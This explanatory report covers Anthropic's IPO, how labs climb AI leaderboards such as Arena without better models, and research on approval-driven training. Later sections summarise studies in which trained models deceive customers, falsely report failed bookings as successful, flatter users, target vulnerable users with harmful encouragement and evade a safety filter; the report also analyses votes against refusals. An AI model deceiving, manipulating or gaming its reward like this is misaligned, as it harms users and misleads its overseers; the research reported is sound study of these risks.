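Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had projected, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The closing price was about 13% below the opening price.

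Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth on Arena's main text leaderboard the following week, the same rank that Chen's buyers objected to. Investors clearly had not insisted on first place. The price also doesn't show that they approved of Anthropic's safety work, because they could have bought for its revenue growth without caring about rank or safety.

Revenue seems to have weighed heavily with investors. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, which Yeni Şafak links to slower growth, falling AI prices and competition from cheaper models. According to thezvi, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked Anthropic down by about 4% over its third-quarter revenue. He thought the fall was small because people already knew its models had been doing poorly. If so, some investors judge the quality of a lab's models before the sales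 figures arrive, and they may consult public rankings when they do.

Some analysts have told investors to consider safety, though not always as a reason to buy. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised them to look for reports of safety incidents and watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit sales. An investor could read this as a warning against carelessness or against too much caution. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

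Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to prioritize speed. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A falling share price could still put pressure on managers, because new shares would raise less money for computing and staff's own shares would be worth less.

### What labs reward their staff for

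Chen's story about promotion remains second-hand. No frontier lab appears to publish its rules for promoting researchers or setting their bonuses, so outsiders can't check whether Arena rank counts for more than accurate answers. There is also no public first-hand account from a former employee who won or lost a promotion because of a leaderboard.

In the best-documented case of a lab paying people to raise a model's rank, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had contractors working to move Grok up Arena's web-development leaderboard and beat Claude. Arena's chief executive replied that this was a normal part of developing a model.

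He has a point, because if contractors show a model how to build better web pages, it may climb the table by becoming more useful. Visitors to this leaderboard can also try the pages that the models build, which makes some faults easier to notice than in confidently worded text. But an attractive page can still have insecure code, and training a model to win votes could leave that problem unfixed.

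The project shows that xAI was willing to spend money on rank, which makes Chen's account more believable. It doesn't show that contractors got bonuses or that xAI's own researchers got promotions when Grok moved up. Meta also appears to have cared about rank, since in 2025 it entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that differed from the one it released. At OpenAI, the better-documented targets are for ChatGPT usage rather than rank.

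Staff who are paid partly in shares also usually gain when their lab's expected sales rise, because a share is a claim on the company's future profits. This gives them a reason to want whatever customers will pay for, which may or may not be a high rank.

Most individual decisions, though, would change an employee's wealth very little. Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting staff options and similar awards, implies roughly 18 billion shares. A researcher with 50,000 shares would hold $4.15 million in stock, but a launch that added $1 billion to the company's value would make that researcher only about $2,800 richer. A promotion with a $100,000 raise would matter far more, so promotion rules could easily influence what someone works on more than the shares do.

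The same shares can also make staff cautious. A disaster that halved the offer price would cost the researcher more than $2 million, so the researcher has a strong reason to object to a launch that seems reckless. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain or lose personally.

How long staff must keep their shares also affects which faults would lose them money. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Nearly everyone who worked on a model would therefore lose money if customers discovered a fault within weeks. A researcher could have sold long before the price fell if the harm took two years to appear.

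## How can a lab climb a leaderboard without a better model?

A lab can climb a leaderboard without improving its model by testing many versions and publishing only the luckiest score, by tuning its answers to voters' taste, or by entering a version that customers never get. Fixed benchmarks have other weaknesses, such as test questions leaking into the training data.

### How votes become scores

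Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength, β, and finds the set of strengths that best predicts all the votes together. This accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas ranking by share of votes won would overrate a model that had met weak ones. Arena converts each strength into a score with the formula 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its votes against the other model, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. So if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the method predicts that A would win about 76% of votes against C, even if the two have never met.

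That prediction holds only if visitors keep asking similar questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 battles between four models while the questions shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, so a model's place can change even if the model itself stays the same. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked on Arena had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

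Scores also depend partly on luck. For evenly matched models, the typical error in a score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The error is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6 points after 3,000. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold given these errors.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

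Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles between models from 42 companies and research groups. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so they also ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models that April, 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Meta's. Another 10 identified themselves as Google's and 7 as Amazon's.

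These counts rely on models naming their makers correctly. The three months also fell just before a big Meta launch, so Meta may be less unusual than it looks. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, reports that one company tested 27 model versions before making one public, which ranked second.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" comes mostly from researchers at Cohere, a company that builds its own models and enters them on Arena. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. As competitors, they have a motive to complain, but they also have some first-hand knowledge of how Arena treats the labs.

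A lab gains from private tests because it can publish only the best result. Suppose the measured scores of its versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the best version then beats the average version by this much:

| Versions tested | Lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 points |
| 5 | 23 points |
| 10 | 31 points |
| 27 | 40 points |
| 50 | 45 points |

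With ten versions, the lab gains more than the 20 points that separated first place from fifth in late November 2026. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, and going from 27 versions to 50 adds only 5 points.

How much of the 31-point gain is luck depends on the number of votes. If each version gets 3,000 votes, luck spreads the scores by about 6 points, and real differences between the versions must account for most of the remaining spread. About 28 of the 31 points are then real, meaning the chosen version would keep them however many people voted, and about 3 are luck. With only 1,000 votes each, about 9 are luck. If all ten versions were identical, the whole gain would be luck, about 10 points after 3,000 votes each, and it would gradually disappear as new votes came in.

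In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The gain depends on how much they let the versions differ, and outsiders don't know how much a lab's real candidates differ. A summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from just 10 versions, which doesn't fit the simulation. Singh and colleagues also use a shortcut formula that overstates the gain when there are few versions. It would give 43 points rather than 31 in the example above.

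The researchers also tested the idea on Arena's live site. In March 2025 they entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

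Arena objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab can still benefit from noise by entering a model twice and publishing only the higher score. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, each copy's score had a typical error of about 11 points, and publishing the higher of two such scores adds about 6 points on average. The margins for the two larger models also overlap, so luck may explain part of their 38-point gap.

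Arena also calculated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. For 50 identical versions, the exact formula gives about 14 points and the shortcut used by Singh and colleagues gives 18, so the two sides roughly agree on how many points a lab can gain by luck.

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about the gain a lab gets when its versions really differ, which is 28 points in the ten-version example. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement and that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. Singh and colleagues count the gain as bias because it remains however many votes are cast and rivals with fewer entries don't get it.

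Arena is right that these points are real, since visitors do prefer the chosen version. But the test selects only for visitors' preference, so if two candidates are equally accurate, private testing will favor the one with the more charming manner. Singh and colleagues showed in another simulation that a weaker lab with many entries can also overtake a stronger lab that enters once.

In its first reply on social media, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that labs release. This disappointed Willison, because that policy was what worried him. A lab could still submit dozens of models and publish only the best one, and the public would never see the low scores that would show how reliably the lab builds good models.

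### Practising on visitors' questions

A lab that runs its model on its own servers sees every question Arena's visitors put to that model, which can also help it prepare for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues used battle counts to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to about 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI appeared in more than 3.4%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

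Past questions are useful because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three otherwise identical copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena battles. They tested the copies against one of Meta's small Llama models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons. The copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%, more than double the rate of the copy without Arena data.

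On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. This goes a little too far, because a short round of training on conversations rarely teaches a model many new facts, even if it makes the model better at conversation. A test on chat questions from outside Arena would have been more informative.

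Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment can't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But that correlation came from models that other labs had built for general use, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena's questions. The experiment shows that such training greatly improves a model's results on similar questions, but not how many places the model would gain on Arena's leaderboard, where people vote.

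### Longer, tidier and more cheerful answers

In August 2024 Arena's organisers set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured four features of each answer: its length, and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They then added these to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

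P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

Without γz, this is the usual formula, written with strengths instead of scores. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the weight voters seem to give to length. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra words matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones. The other features get similar terms. Arena estimates the strengths and the style weights together, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that the length or formatting of its answers can explain.

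For example, if two equally strong models write answers of 400 and 200 words, z is one third. If γ were 0.6 (an invented figure), the longer answers would win 55% of the votes. Arena would then score the wordier model about 35 points higher without the style term, but would score the two models equally with it.

When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment to real votes, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold text or lists.

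An answer's tone also affects how people vote. In 2025 Arena used a Gemini model to label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not. Arena suspects this is because some visitors asked a chatbot to make fun of them and enjoyed the result. After Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

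Better models may also happen to write more cheerful answers, so these figures don't prove that cheerfulness itself wins votes. Li and colleagues made a similar point about length. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and style control would then take away credit the model deserved. They wanted to run randomised trials, which could settle this. For instance, Arena could show visitors the same content in either a plain or a decorated form, chosen at random.

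A lab can end up with a chatty model without aiming for one. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting bias, found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to cause a significant bias. So a lab that trains on ordinary human preferences may accidentally teach its model to decorate its answers. Style control removes some of the reward for this, but only for the features Arena measures, which in 2024 didn't include tone or emojis.

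### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, its Maverick model immediately ranked second on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users who tried it were puzzled because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. The model on Arena was a slightly different version that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and that users couldn't get.

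Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters, and promised to tighten its own rules. Arena also tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd, behind several models that were many months old.

Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to online services that needed a few more days to set up the model properly. His denial covered training on test questions, which is separate from entering a special version on Arena.

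Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama 4. In January 2026, after leaving the company, he told the Financial Times that the model's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He didn't say that Meta had trained on the tests. He may have had reasons to distance himself from Llama 4, since he hadn't led the work on it and was starting his own company, but his account fits what Arena found.

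The two versions ranked 30 places apart, the clearest example of a rank that gave buyers little information about the model they could use. The experimental version was a real model that voters preferred, and its second place would have been fair by Arena's rules if Meta had released it. Users noticed the mismatch within days, and the launch damaged Meta's reputation. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. Chasing rank may therefore have hurt staff badly, although perhaps only because they were caught.

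### Fixed benchmarks

Voters' taste doesn't affect a test with an answer key, but a model can memorise the answers. Once the questions are online, they can end up in the huge collections of text that labs train on, even if nobody puts them there on purpose.

In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check each fix. The original programmers' fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training and that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

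OpenAI's auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about one in six problems in the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. A test might require a detail that the problem never mentions. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply that detail, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail.

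If those 82 tests rejected every independent solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. Some correct solutions will pass by chance, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model remembered the answers. But once the best models approach that level, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of which is the better programmer. OpenAI recommended that labs report results on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Switching helps for a while, but the public problems in any new benchmark can leak into training data too.

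OpenAI had some stake in this, since a lab can gain by retiring a test on which its rivals do well. But Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

A lab can raise a score without any leak by choosing how to run the model. Many models have settings for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning usually costs more. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at its medium setting on the search leaderboard, while its entries on the main text and web development leaderboards were at the high and maximum settings. Arena names the setting in each entry, but a buyer who remembers only "Claude Opus 5.5" may choose a cheaper setting and get weaker answers.

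The software around the model, called a harness, matters even more in some tests. It gives the model its task, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

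The model was the same on both runs, so a buyer who compared 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be comparing harnesses as well as models. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The higher score is real, and customers may see the same benefit in their own work if they can use the same memory features. But the extra 37 points reflect the whole product, not the model alone, and another lab's model might also gain from a harness designed for it.

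Arena faces the same problem on its coding leaderboard, where it adds "codex-harness" to the names of some OpenAI models. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. As with reasoning settings, the label lets a careful reader compare models tested in the same way, as long as the lab's marketing team doesn't leave it out.

### Arena's new rules

Arena promised several changes in its reply to Singh and colleagues, and its April 2026 rules include most of them. One rule directly addresses what happened with Maverick. A lab that enters a model before release must now confirm in writing that it will release an identical one. If it releases something else, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

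A model that a lab has tested privately also gets only a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. This rule is stricter than the one Arena originally promised, which covered only labs that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. In the ten-version example, they would remove about 3 of the 31 points and leave the other 28.

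Arena didn't adopt the change Singh and colleagues wanted most, which was to publish every private score. They also suggested allowing about three versions at a time, but Arena's published rules set no numerical limit. A lab can also withdraw an unreleased model partway through its test, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop until it has published the score. A lab that fears a bad result therefore has good reason to test in private first.

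Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Labs can choose a system prompt for their public models, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. A lab could use this prompt to adjust its model's manner for Arena without retraining it, although style control would cancel some of the benefit.

Arena now also measures things other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on how they behave during longer tasks, including how often users have to correct them. In October it added an Alignment Index, which checks for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims that work is finished. If buyers consider these tables, labs will have a reason to compete on behaviour that Arena's original votes mostly didn't measure.

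New measures have faults too. Agent Arena's score for "steerability" originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. A lab training its model to maximise the score could therefore have gained by making the model worse. Arena found the problem and changed the formula in September, less than four months after launch.

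### Who pays Arena

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company worth $1.7 billion, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. It sells evaluations to businesses, including the labs whose models it ranks. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a profile for investors, says Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and that its paid evaluations use the same system as the public rankings.

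Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict, because they depend on fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Arena has a reason to allow plenty of private testing and keep the results confidential, since labs value it and might test less if every poor result became public. The risk that Arena writes rules that suit its largest customers is greater than the risk that it sells them higher scores, because the votes are blind and Arena releases its ranking code and part of its data for others to check.

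Arena's business also depends on people believing its rankings. If buyers decided that labs could pay for a higher rank, labs would have little reason to care about their rank or to pay for practice. A lab that disliked a new rule could move its testing budget to a rival such as Surge AI, but it would still want to rank well on the leaderboard that buyers know, so Arena has some room to be stricter than labs would like.

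## Does training for approval or sales make models less accurate or less safe?

Competing for votes would do little harm if voters reliably preferred accurate and careful answers. One way to check is to look at how they judge refusals, because a model that declines a dangerous request is usually following its safety training. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons in which a visitor asked a single question and judged two answers.

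Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used most of them to train a classifier, which was right about 88% of the time on the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, where the model objects to a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, from technical ones, where it lacks the information or ability to help. Voters disliked both, but ethical refusals did far worse:

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
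|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of comparisons with normal answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Responses that combined an ethical concern with an attempt to help won 27%.

OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects unsafe content, did not flag about 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of these were harmless or ambiguous requests, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. That voters disliked the refusals does not mean they wanted dangerous help, and a vote against a model for refusing to tell a joke gives the lab useful information.

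Ethical refusals won only slightly more often when the tool had flagged the prompt (11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts). Even refusals of prompts about hate or illegal activity won only 15% to 17% of the time. These low win rates overstate how much voters disliked refusals, since about half of the refusals on illegal activity ended in a tie, probably because the other model often refused too.

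Pasch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much ethical refusals lower a model's rank. These refusals made up 2.66% of all answers. If a tie counts as half a win, normal answers averaged 0.515 of a win and ethical refusals 0.285. A model that replaced all its ethical refusals with normal answers would gain about 4 Arena points against an equal opponent. Pasch's regression, which adjusts for the models involved and the length of their answers, implies a gain of about 6 points, equal to the gap between fifth and tenth place in late November 2026. A lab could get most of those points by removing needless refusals, but it would gain a little more by also removing the necessary ones.

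### Can a model refuse without losing votes?

A lab can recover some of the lost votes by changing how its model refuses. Pasch found that among refusals on ethical grounds, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Longer refusals often explain the problem or suggest an alternative, so competing for votes in this way could make a model more helpful without making it more dangerous.

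Labs don't seem to have pursued these votes very hard. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and that few contained softeners such as hedges or apologies. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Anthropic was selling Claude very successfully at the time, so commercial pressure had not forced it to drop a style that voters dislike. These figures only cover how models worded their refusals, though, and a lab could keep that style while refusing less often.

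People who rate answers may also be poor judges of when a refusal is necessary. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied how people react to AI guardrails and found that the way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in whether participants thought a response ethically appropriate, while the intent behind the request accounted for 0.04%. If raters barely consider intent, training on their ratings can make a model's refusals more polite without teaching it whom to refuse.

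AI judges may partly correct for this when labs use them to grade answers. Pasch's follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. So a lab that mixes AI grades with user votes would penalise caution less than Arena does, although AI judges may also rate needless refusals too highly.

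*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena data to study how refusals affect competition between labs. They found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open ones, even though they refused more often. The proprietary models' refusals left room for weaker open models to compete for risky requests. In their analysis, applying the same moderation policy to every model could increase the proprietary models' market share.

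A strict lab therefore loses some users to laxer rivals, but it can remain popular if its answers are good enough. Such a lab might support shared rules on refusals, because it would no longer lose those users for being more careful than its rivals.

### Do voters notice when an answer is false?

A model can also lose approval by saying it can't answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were most satisfied with genuine answers, then hallucinations, then refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised its average rating from 1.23 to 1.91. Even with explanations, people who received refusals were slightly less satisfied overall than people whose assistant never refused.

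So a lab that trains only on satisfaction would get higher ratings by letting the model guess when it doesn't know the answer. The lab would also get higher ratings by making the model more knowledgeable, since people liked genuine answers best. The harm comes from guesses on questions the model still can't answer after that training.

Surge AI bases its claim that Arena voters reward falsehood on its own review of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with 52%. It describes two of these votes. In one, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer placed it correctly. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the rectangular pan has almost twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64).

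These errors are real, but the 52% figure is Surge AI's own count. The company has an interest in the result, and nobody independent has reviewed it. Surge AI published the figure under the heading "52% Wrong", although its staff may have disagreed with many of the votes over style or usefulness rather than fact.

The figure is also surprisingly high. Surge's reviewers would have disagreed with about half of the votes that weren't ties if they had picked winners by coin toss. Taken literally, the count implies that Arena votes are almost unrelated to quality as Surge judges it. A sample with many close or disputed comparisons could produce such a result, but it would not represent Arena as a whole.

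*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft of an independent analysis, used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people value in an answer. Voters tended to prefer answers from models that did well on benchmarks. High scores on knowledge tests helped a model win votes on every kind of prompt, which would be very unlikely if voters were choosing at random or judging only by formatting.

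But Caoui also found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers, which could reward labs for training models to sound more certain than their accuracy justifies. Answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while Anthropic's changed little. The increase is consistent with labs responding to voters' preferences but doesn't prove that they did, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can reasonably be more assertive.

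People's errors can also enter a model through the reward models that labs use to train it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanoes form mountains. The reward models sometimes favoured a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. A lab that trains on such a reward model would reward its AI for agreeing with the mistake.

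### Models trained to sell

Votes can show which answers a commercial reward would favour, but finding out how that reward changes a model requires training one. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

In the sales task, a model received a real product description from Amazon's electronics section and wrote two sales pitches for the product. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different life stories. Each customer explained what they thought of the two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it.

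For each product, this training reduces

loss = −log π(m | a),

where a is the product description, m is the winning pitch with its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model assigns to writing m. The loss is lower when the winning pitch is more likely. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the pitch is true, so a false claim that persuades customers gets the same reinforcement as a true one. El and Zou also tried a second method, text feedback, which additionally trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the pitches.

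The election task used the biographies of real candidates for Congress, and the social media task used news articles. After training, El and Zou compared the models with their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales and for disinformation in the other two tasks. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
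|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one example, the untrained model's advertisement for a watch case didn't name the material, while the trained model's advertisement described the case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

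The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by mixing results from different training methods and models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on customers' choices alone and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points, and training on choices alone raised deception by only 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Nobody sold anything, so an "increase in sales" means that customers picked the trained model's pitch more often.

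Some of the increases are also based on very few messages. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose 14%, from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. But Qwen's deceptive social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is far too large an increase to be chance. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive although customers hardly preferred them.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated customers described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average. Populist language in the election messages rose with both audiences. But the harm depended partly on who was judging. With the second audience, disinformation in elections didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

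El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by asking participants to choose between product descriptions Llama wrote before and after training. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but the participants only read them, whereas someone who bought the watch case could discover that it wasn't silicone, return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users' outside knowledge might reduce the deception.

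The experiment is closer to a business tuning a small model to write its advertisements than to a frontier lab training a chatbot. It shows that rewarding persuasion can make a model more deceptive without anyone asking for deception, though this doesn't always happen. The gains and harms were mostly small, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more truthful after text-feedback training, winning 52% of comparisons while disinformation fell by 29%.

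### Training on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a reward closer to the feedback chatbot companies collect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users who rated its answers. They then trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

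The researchers tested four settings. In the first, users talked about a harmful urge, such as drug use, and liked a chatbot that encouraged it. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

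The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. In the booking setting, it falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

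In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users in the therapy setting vulnerable, describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't directly say a user was gullible.

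A lab could easily miss such behaviour. If a model harms 2% of users and testers read 100 randomly chosen conversations, they have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Average satisfaction would also look fine, because most users would get good advice and the vulnerable ones would give high ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't catch it either, since the model scored about the same on them after training with 2% vulnerable users as it had before.

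The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing in ordinary safety training data, but this didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the total. It improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer while still harming vulnerable users.

Filtering worked better. Another AI model read each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful before training. This often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking setting it also changed the type of bad behaviour. The chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and started talking users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

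The researchers used AI models to play the users, with instructions that made some of them reward bad answers. They also chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad answers, or how much harm a frontier lab's own training would do. It does show that a lab can't rely on most users being sensible if the training lets a model treat each user differently.

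### How flattery affects people

People seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did on general requests for advice and similar questions.

They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had clearly decided that the writer was. The models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time. Reddit's voters aren't an authority on morals, and choosing posts this way guarantees that the forum's verdict never excuses the writer. But the models were at least much more lenient than the people these writers asked.

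Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the AI to flatter and another not to, and checked that the flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

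After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 28%. The flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may help explain these effects.

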